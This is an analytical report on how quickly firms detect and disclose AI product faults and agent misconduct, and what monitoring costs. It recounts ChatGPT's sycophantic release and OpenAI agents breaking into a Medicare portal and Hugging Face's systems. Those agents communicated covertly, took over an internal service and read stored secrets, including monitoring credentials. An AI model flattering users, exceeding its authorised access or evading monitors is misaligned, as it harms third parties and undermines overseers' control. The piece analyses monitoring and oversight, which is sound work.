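News reports often don't distinguish between the date a company detected an error and the date it first disclosed it, so the table lists the two separately. Where a company gives only the date of its repair, the table uses that as the latest possible detection date. An empty cell means that the accounts named below give no date or signal.

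| Case | First wrong action | Detected | By whom, from what signal | Affected party told | Made public |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT: flattery | 24 April 2025 | By 27 April | OpenAI, from user feedback and internal signals | 29 April | 29 April |
| Claude: misrouted requests | 5 August 2025 | By 4 September | Anthropic, from user complaints | By 17 September | By 17 September |
| Claude: corrupted text | 25 August 2025 | By 2 September | Anthropic, from user complaints | By 17 September | By 17 September |
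| Claude: faulty word choice | 25 August 2025 | By 4 September | Anthropic | By 17 September | By 17 September |
| Meta: exposed data | | | | | By 18 March 2026 |
| Claude Code: less reasoning by default | 4 March 2026 | Soon afterwards | Users, from their own work | 4 March | By 23 April |
| Claude Code: lost reasoning | 26 March 2026 | By 10 April | Anthropic, from user complaints | By 23 April | By 23 April |
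| Claude Code: instruction to be brief | 16 April 2026 | By 20 April | Anthropic, from a wider set of tests | By 23 April | By 23 April |
| OpenAI agent in a Medicare portal | 18 June 2026 | By 12 August | OpenAI, from a review of old runs | 10 September | 24 September |
| OpenAI agents at Hugging Face | 9 July 2026 | Hugging Face by 13 July, OpenAI on 20 July | OpenAI, while following up an alert about other activity | 20 July | 16 July by Hugging Face, 21 July by OpenAI |

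The agents in the last two cases were doing internal research and tests for OpenAI, without the safeguards it applies to its products, so they were not deployed in the usual sense. But they acted on other organisations' live systems, and OpenAI, like any firm with a deployed agent, had to notice errors from its own records.

The Meta row is nearly empty because the accounts give a duration and few dates. According to ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent*, an engineer asked a technical question on an internal forum, and a colleague's AI agent posted an answer without permission. Acting on that answer exposed a large amount of data to engineers who were not authorized to see it. *Meta AI agent exposes sensitive data in internal leak* (Knowles, 2026) reports that the incident lasted about two hours. The case was public by 18 March, the date of OECD's *Meta AI Agent Causes Unauthorized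 Data Exposure in Sev 1 Security Incident* (2026). Two hours is fast, but the delay should be measured from when the agent gave the bad advice, which may have been some time before anyone followed it.

### Faults that users noticed first

Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three infrastructure faults that made some of Claude's answers worse. The first began on 5 August, when Anthropic started sending some requests to servers set up for much longer inputs. At first this affected 0.8% of requests to the Sonnet 4 model. Users began complaining early that month, but Anthropic couldn't tell their complaints from the usual variation in feedback. On 29 August, a routine change in how Anthropic spread work across servers made the fault far more common. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. Complaints jumped on the day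 of the change, but nobody immediately connected the two. Anthropic deployed a fix on 4 September, 30 days after the fault began.

Ordinary tests would have had little chance of catching this fault in its first weeks. If a model normally answers 80% of questions correctly, its score on a 1,000-question test varies by chance, with a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points. If 0.8% of the questions went to the wrong server and all of them failed, the score would drop by only about 0.6 points. The real drop was probably smaller, since Claude often recovered from isolated mistakes. Engineers also couldn't freely read the bad conversations, because Anthropic's privacy rules limit their access, especially to conversations that users haven't submitted as feedback.

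The second fault should have been much easier to spot. From 25 August, Claude sometimes put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions. A simple program could have flagged the first such answer, and Anthropic has since added tests for unexpected characters to its release process. But the fault lasted until 2 September on Sonnet 4, although Anthropic may have removed it from another model, Opus 4.1, five days earlier. The programmer Simon Willison quotes a company notice about a 56.5-hour decline in Opus 4.1's quality that ended on 28 August, which matches the dates of this fault.

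The third fault affected how Claude chose its next words. Anthropic withdrew the change that caused it from one model on 4 September, and from another on 12 September after noticing user reports consistent with the same fault.

Half a year later, the same thing happened in Claude Code. Users reported very different symptoms depending on when they used the product and which features they relied on, according to InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces the complaints to three separate changes that overlapped in time and together looked like a general decline.

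The first change, on 4 March, made Claude reason less by default, because long pauses had made the program seem frozen. Anthropic explained the change in the product, but users soon complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent. Anthropic then made the setting easier to see and change, but most users kept the new default. The company took a month to accept that the complaints were right, and restored the old default on 7 April, 34 days after the change.

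The second change, on 26 March, contained a bug. Once a session had been idle for more than an hour, the software kept deleting Claude's record of its own earlier reasoning, which made Claude forgetful and repetitive. The bug got past human and automated code reviews, several kinds of test, and employees' own use of the product. Two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce inside the company. Finding and confirming the cause took more than a week, and the fix came on 10 April.

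Anthropic later ran its automated reviewer on the faulty code again. Given all the relevant code as context, Claude Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This suggests that better models will catch more such faults before release. However, the test covered only one bug, in code Anthropic already knew was faulty, so it did not measure how many false alarms the reviewer would raise on sound code.

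The third change was an instruction for Claude to keep its messages short. Anthropic released it on 16 April, after several weeks of internal testing had shown no harm. Because Anthropic was already investigating complaints about the earlier faults, it then ran broader tests. One showed a 3% drop in performance, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April. Without that investigation, the fault might have lasted much longer.

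OpenAI detected its flattering version of ChatGPT faster than Anthropic detected most of these faults, but it also had a warning before release. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), some expert testers felt the new version behaved slightly oddly. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, the tendency to please the user at the expense of honesty or good sense. Users in a small trial seemed to like the new version, and OpenAI gave that result more weight than its testers' doubts.

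The rollout began on Thursday 24 April. By Sunday the problem was clear, and OpenAI changed the model's instructions that night. It began restoring the previous version on Monday. *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* was OpenAI's first statement, and a forum thread of the same title dates it to 29 April. It reports that 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, so even three days meant a great many conversations.

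Claude's users complained about worse answers, but many of ChatGPT's users approved of the flattery they got. OpenAI had also added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the model's training, which it thinks helped cause the problem. The trial relied partly on the same kind of rating, so it was poorly suited to revealing the fault.

### Where the Medicare delay arose

In June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained unauthorised access to files on a statistics portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patient records. Australia's deputy prime minister called the impact "relatively minor", according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*.

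Tom's Hardware's *Australian PM says OpenAI took 84 days to email agency* counts from 18 June, the date in America. In Australia it was already early on 19 June, which makes the wait just under 83 days. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* reconstructs the stages from emails and messages tabled in the Australian parliament:

| Stage, in Australian dates | Length |
|---|---|
| Breach to OpenAI's first internal record of it (19 June to 12 August at the latest) | Up to 54 days |
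| Internal record to email (12 August to 10 September) | At least 29 days |
| Email to the moment staff at the government agency saw it (10 to 11 September) | About 36 hours |
| Staff seeing it to the public announcement (11 to 24 September) | 13 days |

Detection took about two thirds of the 83 days, and telling Australia took the rest. OpenAI attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts", according to ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’*. OpenAI's email then went to an inbox for tip-offs from the public, which staff checked once a day.

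The feedback latency also depends on who counts as able to act. OpenAI could stop its own agents once it knew, but only Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, could repair the weakness the agent had used. For that weakness, the feedback latency was 84 days, from the breach until 11 September.

Services Australia also had a chance to notice the breach in June. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the portal had repeatedly refused the agent's requests, and that the prime minister said an investigation would examine why government systems had missed the breach. OpenAI found it only when it went back through billions of agent runs after the Hugging Face case.

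### Three warnings before Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets that much of the industry uses. The agents were looking for material that would help them with the test. OpenAI's technical report on the incident lists three occasions when its staff had seen related behaviour.

Around 26 May, an internal team noticed agents leaving messages for one another and reaching the internet when they shouldn't have been able to. On 27 June a security tool flagged unusual activity on the research network. Responders traced it to agents taking the cybersecurity test, and the on-call staff advised that the test didn't need to stop. On 5 July another alert followed the failure of an internal service that the agents had been using heavily. The responders found that agents had taken control of the service,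 so they shut it down and made repairs. The leaders responsible for incident response still didn't understand that the agents were communicating, or why it mattered. The tests resumed on 7 July.

Hugging Face dates the first recorded action in the attack to 9 July, and the agents entered its live systems on 11 July. Hugging Face cut off their access on 13 July, according to Dubach's *The OpenAI–Hugging Face Incident in Plain English*, and disclosed the attack on 16 July. The next day OpenAI, as a customer, asked Hugging Face whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.

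OpenAI's alert on 19 July was about different activity, inside OpenAI's systems. While investigating it, staff found stolen Hugging Face credentials and asked Hugging Face to cancel them. Hugging Face had already replaced two of them after its own breach, which is how OpenAI realised that both companies were investigating the same incident (Willison, 2026, *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*). OpenAI therefore learned of the attack nine days after the agents entered Hugging Face's live systems, and none of the alerts in its timeline was about the attack.

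Unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company* likewise say that OpenAI noticed only well after the threat was over. The independent evidence is limited, however. OpenAI asked two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to analyse the incident, but only for 7 to 13 July, according to Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026). That period leaves out all three warnings and the six days between the end of the attack and OpenAI's alert, so the main source for those dates is OpenAI itself.

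### A monitor that covered only some of the agents

These cases are somewhat at odds with OpenAI's March 2026 account of monitoring its internal coding agents. According to SecurityBrief New Zealand, the monitoring system had examined tens of millions of runs over five months, and no real conversation had triggered the highest level of alert. About 1,000 had triggered a moderate alert, many because employees deliberately provoked bad behaviour. Safety and security staff reviewed these conversations.

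That is about seven alerts a day, which a small team can read. If the system examined 20 million runs, it raised one moderate alert for every 20,000.

OpenAI also reported that the monitor had flagged every interaction that employees reported separately, along with others they hadn't reported. The strength of this evidence depends on the number of employee reports. A monitor that misses a quarter of all problems would still catch all of ten reported problems about one time in eighteen, but would almost never catch all of a hundred. Employees also report only what they can see, and a subtle error may escape both them and the monitor, so agreement with their reports is good evidence that the monitor catches conspicuous problems but much weaker evidence that it catches subtle ones.

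The March figures can be accurate despite the summer's failures, because OpenAI's monitoring of agents' reasoning had concentrated on coding rather than on research workloads such as training and testing. The agents that entered the Medicare portal and Hugging Face were not among those OpenAI monitored most closely.

The Medicare breach went unnoticed for so long almost entirely because of a gap in monitoring coverage. A monitor that checked every run a week late could have cut the delay from 54 days to seven, if it recognised the breach. Much faster monitoring of coding agents would have made no difference.

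The Hugging Face incident is harder to classify. Wider coverage would probably have helped, and OpenAI says its current monitor would have alerted the security team more than a day before the breach. This is plausible, but OpenAI is judging its own system in hindsight. An alert also helps only if someone acts on it. On 27 June the right people received an alert, traced it to the right test and let the test continue. Another alert in July might have led to the same decision.

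Response speed mattered once the agents were active inside OpenAI's own systems. The alert on 19 July came at 12:03 UTC, and responders began stopping the test at 17:37. In those five and a half hours, according to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the agents read 956 stored secrets, including credentials for OpenAI's security monitoring tool. They also solved the exercise they had been working on, three minutes before responders began stopping the test.

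The quality faults went unnoticed for another reason. Anthropic and OpenAI were already testing and monitoring the products, but their measurements were too noisy to show the faults or covered the wrong things. Running the same tests more often would have helped only with the noise.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic changed

OpenAI is extending its monitoring of models' reasoning and actions to training and testing, and eventually to every workload in which a model has tools. It aims to notify staff within 30 minutes of a monitor flagging something worrying. The most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If the safety, security and research teams can't confirm within 30 minutes that such an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.

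The last rule may be the most important change because it would require staff to have a reason to let a test continue. In June, they let the test go on because they saw no need to stop it. If the rule had applied on 19 July, with 30 minutes for the notification and 30 for the decision, the agents should have stopped by 13:03, before they read the secrets at 14:43.

OpenAI is also building tools to halt every test of a given kind at once, and to end tests automatically when nobody answers a page. It plans to define which behaviour staff must escalate and who may pause work. However, if monitors flagged research runs as often as they flagged coding runs, a billion runs would produce about 50,000 moderate alerts. The real rate could be lower or higher, but OpenAI will need either many more reviewers or a good way to discard false alarms.

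On 16 September, OpenAI published a framework for reporting misbehaviour to outsiders. Tom's Hardware reports that cases affecting a third party go on a "Slow Track", where OpenAI intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. OpenAI had known about the Medicare breach for a month by then, but the six reports it published with the framework did not appear to include the breach.

After the faults of 2025, Anthropic promised more sensitive tests, continuous testing on the live service, and better tools for investigating user feedback while preserving privacy. Claude Code still had faults the following spring. These were in the product built around the model and did not affect the underlying service, so the new tests might have worked as intended and still missed them.

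Anthropic's second round of changes focuses on the product. More employees will use exactly the version that customers have, and Anthropic will run a broad set of tests on every change to Claude Code's standing instructions. It will release changes that might make Claude less capable gradually, after a waiting period. Anthropic still says it could find the faults only because users sent specific, reproducible examples.

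### Errors missing from the table

The table can't give an average delay, because it contains only errors that someone eventually detected. If OpenAI hadn't searched its old runs after the Hugging Face attack, the Medicare breach might still be unknown. Axios reports that in the weeks after that attack, Anthropic and Meta also disclosed break-ins by their models during testing. One company's incident may prompt others to look harder or to speak up, so the number of known cases may depend partly on how hard companies look.

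Slow detections are also underrepresented because agents are new. Suppose 100 errors happen on the same day, and people notice half of them after 10 days and the other half after 400. A researcher who collects cases a year later finds only the first 50, with an average delay of 10 days, while the true average is 205 days.

Errors caught very quickly are missing too, because few companies publish a post-mortem about a mistake that an employee corrected in five minutes. The founder of PocketOS noticed the deletion there within ten minutes, but the case became known because of the damage it did. Nearly all the cases in the table also come from three large AI companies, two of which published detailed accounts of their own failures. A retailer that paid out wrong refunds for a month would have little reason to publish such an account.

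A firm could get a better figure from its own records, for example by having people grade 1,000 random runs from six months ago and checking which of the errors anyone had already reported. If the graders found 50 errors and staff had known about 20 of them, 60% had gone unnoticed for six months. This method would miss errors that the graders couldn't recognise, but unlike the published cases, it would include errors that nobody had noticed before.

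## When faster detection saves money

A fault costs money for as long as it runs, but a firm also pays to look for faults, whether or not it finds any. The total cost has six parts: the harm while the fault runs, the repair, the telemetry, the detectors that analyze it, the people who review what the detectors flag, and the time those people lose to false alarms. Faster detection reduces the harm and sometimes the repair bill, but it usually raises the other four costs.

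Suppose a retailer much larger than the one that sold the kettle has an agent that handles 500 refund cases an hour, day and night. A fault makes the agent get 2% of cases wrong, at a loss of $40 each, which costs the retailer 500 × 2% × $40 = $400 an hour. The retailer loses $19,200 if it notices the fault after 48 hours, but only $800 if it notices after 2 hours.

The $18,400 saving justifies the monitoring only if such faults occur often enough. The retailer could spend up to $18,400 a month on faster detection without losing money if one fault occurred each month, but only about $1,500 a month if one occurred each year. Cutting the delay further, from 2 hours to 2 minutes, would save less than $800 per fault.

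### Checking a sample of the work

The simplest way to look for faults is to have people review a random sample. Suppose they review 1% of the agent's outputs and recognise 90% of the errors they see. They then have a 0.9% chance of catching each wrong output, so on average about 111 wrong outputs (1 ÷ 0.009) go out before they catch the first. At 10 wrong outputs an hour, that takes 11 hours and costs about $4,400. The delay varies a good deal by chance, and for one fault in ten it exceeds 25 hours.

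A single wrong refund doesn't prove that there is a fault. Suppose the agent makes about 12 errors on an ordinary day, and the reviewers catch one of these roughly every nine days. Two catches on the same day would be much stronger evidence of a fault, but waiting for the second doubles the average detection delay to 22 hours.

A 1% sample is 120 cases a day. At 10 minutes each, they take 20 hours to review, which costs $600 if reviewers earn $30 an hour. Doubling the sample would halve the delay and save about $2,200 per fault, but it would cost another $600 a day, so it saves money only if such a fault occurs at least once every three or four days.

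The figure of 111 wrong refunds doesn't depend on how busy the agent is. A retailer handling 50 cases an hour would issue the same number before its reviewers caught one, but it would take 111 hours instead of 11. A small firm that samples the same percentage of cases as a large one will therefore detect faults much more slowly, but it won't lose more money per fault.

### The cost of false alarms

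Software can read every output, but it will flag some correct ones. On an ordinary day, the agent gets 12 of its 12,000 cases wrong. A detector that catches 90% of errors and wrongly flags 2% of correct decisions raises about 251 flags, of which 11 are actual errors. Reviewing the flags at 10 minutes each takes 42 hours, and about 96% of that time is spent on correct refunds.

The detector loses money on such a day because the review costs about $1,250, while the 11 wrong refunds are worth $432 even if the retailer recovers all of them. Suppose the detector is made less sensitive, so that it catches only 60% of errors but wrongly flags only 0.2% of correct decisions. It now raises about 31 flags, 7 of them actual errors. Reviewing them costs $156 and recovers $288. The less sensitive detector is the better choice because errors are rare, so most of the review cost comes from false alarms.

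A stricter detector is usually slower as well, but in this example the difference is small. Once the fault begins, the agent makes 10 errors an hour. The sensitive detector flags its first error after about 7 minutes on average, and the strict detector after 10. The retailer can also count the flags without reading them. With the sensitive detector, the fault raises the count from about 10 an hour to 19, a rise that would happen by chance every few days. With the strict detector, the count rises from about 1 to 7, which would happen by chance about once in three months. The strict detector therefore gives clearer evidence of this fault, but it would be useless against a fault whose errors were too subtle for it to flag.

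False alarms also tire the people who review them. Security teams have worked with automatic alerts for longer, and Srikumar and Nguyen report that security analysts face thousands of alerts a day and routinely miss critical signals, and that 71% of staff in security operations centres experience burnout. A reviewer who sees 22 good refunds for every bad one may start approving them out of habit. If she recognised only half of the real errors, the retailer would recover $216 a day for the same $1,250.

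A firm could avoid the review by letting software correct whatever the detector flags, but then a false alarm can turn a right decision into a wrong one. Dastidar gives the condition under which such a checker does more good than harm:

(1 − p) × c × r > p × f × b

Here p is the share of steps that are right before the check, c is the share of errors the checker flags, and r is the share of those it repairs. The false-alarm rate, f, is the share of correct steps it flags by mistake, and b is the share of false alarms in which the correction spoils a good result. The refund agent has p = 99.9%, c = 90% and f = 2%. If r is 75%, roughly what Dastidar measured on spreadsheets, the checker does net harm when it spoils more than about 3.4% of the correct refunds it flags.

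Dastidar observed no such damage in the spreadsheet tests. Another of his checkers, which rejects questions based on invented facts or methods, accepted all 100 legitimate questions he gave it, but he estimates that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 3.6%. At that rate, an agent that handles 12,000 cases a day could trigger more than 400 false alarms daily, so a firm needs a much larger test before it can predict its review costs.

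### How often to check

Factories faced the same trade-off long before AI agents. On a control chart, a worker plots the average of a small sample at regular intervals, such as the average weight of five packets every hour. When a point falls outside set limits, someone looks for a cause. Duncan introduced the first cost model for these charts in 1956, according to *A Multi-objective Economic Statistical Design of the CUSUM chart* (2024). His model is used to find the sample size, sampling interval and limits that together give about the highest average net income. With production otherwise unchanged, this means minimising the combined cost of faults and of looking for them.

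A simplified version with only the interval to choose shows how this works. Suppose the retailer tests its live agent on old cases with known answers. Each test costs $10 and always reveals a fault if there is one. A fault begins once every 30 days on average and does $400 of harm an hour. If the retailer tests every h hours, a fault runs for half that time on average before the next test, so:

cost per hour = b / h + λ × L × h / 2

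In this formula, b is the cost of a test, λ is the number of faults per hour (1/720) and L is the harm per hour. The cost is lowest when h = √(2b / (λ × L)), which here is 6 hours. The last column of the table adds the cost of false alarms, assuming that one test in 20 raises a false alarm and that each takes $600 of engineers' time to investigate.

| Interval | Tests in 30 days | Cost of tests | Harm from one fault | Total | Total with false alarms |
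|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 hour | 720 | $7,200 | $200 | $7,400 | $29,000 |
| 6 hours | 120 | $1,200 | $1,200 | $2,400 | $6,000 |
| 12 hours | 60 | $600 | $2,400 | $3,000 | $4,800 |
| 24 hours | 30 | $300 | $4,800 | $5,100 | $6,000 |

Hourly tests find the fault soonest but cost more overall than daily ones. False alarms add $30 to the average cost of a test, which raises the best interval between tests from 6 hours to 12.

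Because of the square root, a retailer with four times as many cases should test only twice as often. If the price of a test fell from $10 to 10 cents and there were no false alarms, the best interval would be 36 minutes and the monthly total would be $240. *The Bayesian process control with multiple assignable causes* (2012), which uses a more complicated model, also finds that the best interval lengthens as sampling becomes more expensive and shrinks towards zero when sampling is free. Continuous monitoring is therefore the cheapest choice only if both the checks and their false alarms cost almost nothing.

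Duncan's model also covers the control limits, which set how far a reading may stray before it triggers an alarm. Zou (2000), in *An economic Shewhart control chart adjustment strategy for the twenty-first century*, found that the total cost falls and then rises as the limits widen. Tight limits can cause false alarms that cost more than the firm saves by detecting faults quickly, while wide limits let too many bad products leave the factory. Montgomery, Heikes and Mance (1975), in *Economic Design of Fraction Defective Control Charts*, built a similar model for products that are either good or defective. This is closer to a refund decision than a measurement such as a packet's weight. Their model also allows for several kinds of fault with different error rates.

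Few firms seem to have used these methods. *An economic comparison of inspection and control charting using simulation* (1997) noted that no analytical approach to designing charts economically had found wide use. Ho (2023), in *Shewhart control chart*, a lecture at the University of São Paulo, says that people still choose the sampling interval arbitrarily. One difficulty is that the formula needs λ, the frequency of faults, and a firm knows only about the faults it has found. If it has missed three out of four, the true λ is four times its estimate, and it should test twice as often.

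The risk of a fault also changes over time. Zou's chart tightens its limits after a machine has run for a while, which in his example saves $44 an hour compared with fixed limits. This suits machines that wear out, but most of the faults Anthropic and OpenAI described in their products began with a change to the product. A firm would therefore do better to check an agent most closely just after each update. A 1986 thesis, *Determining the most appropiate [sic] sampling interval for a Shewhart X-chart*, used Duncan's model to adjust the interval to the current rate of faults, and the same method could set a shorter interval for the days after an update.

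### Cheap checks before expensive ones

A firm can lower the cost of each check with a cascade, which runs the expensive check only on cases that a cheap one has flagged. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) traces the idea to 2001 work on recognising objects in images, in which a first layer that needed little computation rejected the vast majority of candidates.

Anthropic has published detailed figures for its staged classifiers, which screen for jailbreaks. These are prompts designed to get past a model's safeguards, especially those against helping to make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The first version increased compute costs by 23.7%, according to *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) says the calculation used the average length of 1,000 exchanges from Claude.ai, the company's chat service. The figure may therefore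 differ for agents, which often read much longer inputs.

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes how Anthropic reduced this cost. Anthropic first replaced the separate checks on questions and answers with a single classifier that reads both together, which was harder to fool but cost 50% more. It then added a smaller model, at about a third of the larger one's cost, to screen all the traffic and pass on about 10%. Together, the two stages cost about 43% of what the larger model would have cost on all the traffic (1/3 + 1/10). The smaller model accounted for about 77% of that, so the next saving had to come from the first stage.

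For the final version, Anthropic replaced the small model with a linear probe, a simple formula applied to numbers that the main model already computes while writing its answer. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe on one open model would need about 377,000 operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for even a small separate classifier. In a month-long trial, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic for a closer look, and the full system would have refused 0.05%. The first stage can raise many false alarms without annoying users because its flags don't by themselves lead to a refusal.

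The final system has 3.5% of the first version's 23.7% overhead, or about 0.8%, which agrees with the roughly 1% that Anthropic reports. Staging accounts for only part of the saving. The two-stage version was 5.4 times cheaper than the single classifier it replaced, but an updated classifier without staging would have been three times cheaper.

The improvement in false alarms is less clear. Anthropic reports that refusals of harmless requests fell 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%. But in the comparison by Cunningham and colleagues, the older type of system refused 0.073% of live traffic, and the two-stage system without the probe refused 0.036%. The final system was the hardest to break. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older type.

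A retailer that rents a model through an API can't copy the probe because it can't see the model's internal numbers, but it can have a stronger model re-examine the 251 daily flags before a person sees them. If the stronger model dismisses 95% of the false alarms and keeps 95% of the real errors, about 22 flags a day remain, 10 of them real, and the daily review takes less than four hours instead of 42.

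The table gives the retailer's full account for a 30-day month with one fault. The prices are invented: $500 to repair the fault, $2 to correct the books for each wrong refund it caused, 0.2 cents to store a trace, 1 cent to run the first check and 5 cents to run the second.

| Cost | Fault noticed after 48 hours, no detector | Detector, people review every flag | Two stages, people review what is left |
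|---|---|---|---|
| Harm while the fault runs | $19,200 | $800 | $800 |
| Repair | $1,460 | $540 | $540 |
| Everyday errors that nobody catches | $14,400 | $1,440 | $2,088 |
| Telemetry | – | $720 | $720 |
| Detectors | – | $3,600 | $3,976 |
| Review of real errors | – | $1,620 | $1,539 |
| Review of false alarms | – | $35,964 | $1,798 |
| Total | $35,060 | $44,684 | $11,461 |

With a single detector, the retailer notices the fault 46 hours sooner than with no detector but still ends up worse off financially. Adding the second stage keeps detection just as fast and makes it worth the cost. Storing the traces costs very little by comparison.

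The estimate assumes that the retailer can recover the money from an everyday wrong refund once a reviewer confirms the error. If it can't, the staged system costs about $23,800 a month, which is still less than having no detector. It also assumes that the stronger model can identify false flags. If both models mistake the same unusual but valid refunds for errors, the stronger model will dismiss far fewer than 95% of the false flags.

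*Exstill* (2026), a paper on a chip for running language models, points out that with staged monitoring, the strong classifier sees only the traffic that the cheap one flags, so it can't correct what the cheap one misses. The paper also notes that OpenAI sometimes runs its more thorough safety check while the model continues working, so that users don't have to wait. With an agent, the result could arrive after the agent has made a payment. It can also remain expensive for large companies to monitor agents. OpenAI monitors all uses of GPT-6 Astra in which the model has tools, and according to *Exstill*, the company says this takes significant compute.

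### More monitoring where more is at stake

A firm can also focus its reviewers' time on the cases where errors cost the most. Suppose 600 of the retailer's 12,000 daily cases involve refunds of $325 and the other 11,400 involve refunds of $25, which keeps the average at $40. With the single detector described above, the $325 refunds produce about 13 flags a day, which cost $63 to review and recover $176 on average. The $25 refunds produce about 238 flags, which cost $1,190 to review and recover $257. The retailer should review the flags on the $325 refunds and either skip those on the $25 refunds or use a stricter detector for the $25 refunds.

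The operator shouldn't ignore the cheap refunds completely, because a fault that affects thousands of them is expensive. A count of flags or a small random sample is enough to find such a fault, and neither requires anyone to read 238 flags a day.

The same applies to records. Srikumar and Nguyen argue that storing and processing a log of every model call, reasoning step and tool call would be impractically expensive for a bank that uses agents to handle new clients. They recommend deciding deliberately how much detail to log. The retailer might keep full traces for large refunds and only a few fields, such as the amount and the policy version, for small ones.

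A refund's value doesn't always reflect the harm. If the agent wrongly refuses $25 to a customer who needs the money, she bears the loss, and the retailer's accounts may even look better. At the bank Srikumar and Nguyen describe, whoever reviews a flag has to decide whether the agent made a defensible judgment or discriminated against the client, which takes expertise as well as time. Cases like these may deserve close review even when little money is involved.

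### Whether late errors cost more

These calculations all assume that harm grows steadily with time, which isn't true of every fault. The agent at PocketOS deleted the database in nine seconds, and leaving it running for another hour might have done no more harm. But the OpenAI agents that were reading stored secrets could have used each new credential to reach more systems, so later hours may have been more dangerous than earlier ones.

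Sellers of security tools often cite surveys in which the data breaches that took longest to find and contain also cost the most. This pattern doesn't show how much a company would save by finding the same breach sooner. Suppose breaches at large companies take 300 days to resolve and cost $10 million, while those at small companies take 100 days and cost $2 million, because large companies have more systems to search and more customers to compensate. Slow breaches would then cost five times as much on average, even if resolving them faster would not have saved any money. A skilled attacker may also hide for longer and steal more. A seller that pays for such a survey also has an interest in its result.

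A similar belief in software engineering is that a mistake becomes much more expensive to fix the longer it stays in a program. In *Are Delayed Issues Harder to Resolve?*, Menzies, Nichols and colleagues (2016) traced nearly every citation for this belief to a 1981 book and related works, which drew on large projects from the 1970s. In those projects, the cost of a fix could rise a hundredfold before the software was delivered. Menzies and colleagues also asked 16 professional programmers about eleven common beliefs, and the programmers agreed most with the version of this one about mistakes in a program's requirements.

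They then tested it on 171 software projects from 2006 to 2014, whose developers had logged their working time to the minute and recorded where each of about 47,000 defects arose and where they removed it. A typical coding mistake took 10 minutes to fix in code review, 13 in a test of the whole system and 16 in acceptance testing with users. A mistake in the requirements took 13 minutes when developers found it in the first review and 24 in the system test. The only statistically significant increase was a threefold rise for planning mistakes that developers found when testing individual parts of the program.

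This is good evidence against a general rule that delay multiplies the cost of a fix, but it doesn't show that delay adds nothing to the cost. Fix times varied so much that even the near doubling for requirements mistakes was not statistically significant. The slowest tenth of those fixes took at least 42 minutes in the first review and at least 126 minutes in the system test. Most of the projects were small, with a median of six people and 61 days, and all followed a development method promoted by the employer of two of the researchers. The data also stop before delivery, so they include no defects that customers found.

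Menzies and colleagues measured the effort of repair, which is a small part of the retailer's costs. An engineer could remove last year's returns policy from the search index about as quickly on day 12 as on day 1. By day 12, however, the agent would have issued many more wrong refunds, and someone would have to correct the books for each one. The study therefore weakens the claim that old faults are harder to fix, but not the claim that a faulty agent does more harm the longer it runs. Duncan left the cost of repair out of his model, which makes sense if a repair costs about the same whenever the fault is found.

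### Spending the savings on more agents

If checking becomes cheaper, a firm may use the savings to run more agents. Catalini and colleagues observe that the first widely adopted AI systems produced chat, images and short pieces of code, all of which people can check in seconds. If easy checking helped those uses spread, making other work easier to check should help agents spread further. Their proposed ceiling on the risk from unverified work would permit this growth.

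Total harm could then stay the same or rise even though the firm notices each fault sooner. If every agent has its own faults at the same rate, halving the time to detection halves the harm per agent, and doubling the number of agents cancels the gain. In the refund example, cutting the delay from 48 hours to 2 reduces the harm per fault to one twenty-fourth, so the retailer would need more than 24 such agents in place of one before its total losses exceeded the original $19,200 a month. Losses could exceed that amount with fewer agents if the retailer gave the new ones riskier work.

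This is an inference from firms' incentives, not a measured effect. The software company that He and colleagues studied merged far more code as automated review spread, but it had also set a goal of doubling output, and the researchers did not test whether cheaper review caused any of the growth.

Firms may also check too little when others bear part of the harm, as Catalini and colleagues warn. In the simplified version of Duncan's model, suppose customers bear $300 of the $400 in hourly harm. The retailer then counts only the other $100 and tests every 12 hours instead of every 6. Its own costs fall from $1,500 to $1,200 a month, but the total cost to the retailer and its customers rises from $2,400 to $3,000. If tests were cheaper, the retailer would test more often, but it would still wait twice as long between tests as the interval that minimizes the total cost.

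## Why records are hard to join across organisations

The cost calculations above assume that the retailer can read every record of its agent's work. But many firms rent their agents, and the records of one refund may then belong to four companies.

### One refund in four sets of records

Suppose a customer has bought two lamps for €40 each and wants to return one. The retailer rents its refund agent from a software vendor. The agent uses a language model run by a third company and pays refunds through a payment firm. The agent should refund €40 but refunds €80, the price of the whole order. The night before, the model provider had replaced the model with a new version under the same name, and the new version follows the vendor's instruction to "refund the order" more literally.

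| Company | Its own reference | What it records | What it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model provider | Request number | The text sent to the model, the model's reasoning and answer, the exact version | Whether anyone paid the refund, and what the customer sent back |
| Agent vendor | Trace identifier | The customer's message, each step, the payment order | The change of version, the model's full reasoning, the parcel |
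| Retailer | Order number | The order, the parcel, the refund in its accounts | The agent's steps |
| Payment firm | Payment number | €80 to the customer's card on the retailer's account | The reason for the refund, and whether a person or an agent ordered it |

Finding the error doesn't require joined records. The vendor could have caught it within seconds by having a program compare the number of lamps in the request with the amount. The retailer could catch it six days later, when the parcel arrives with one lamp in it.

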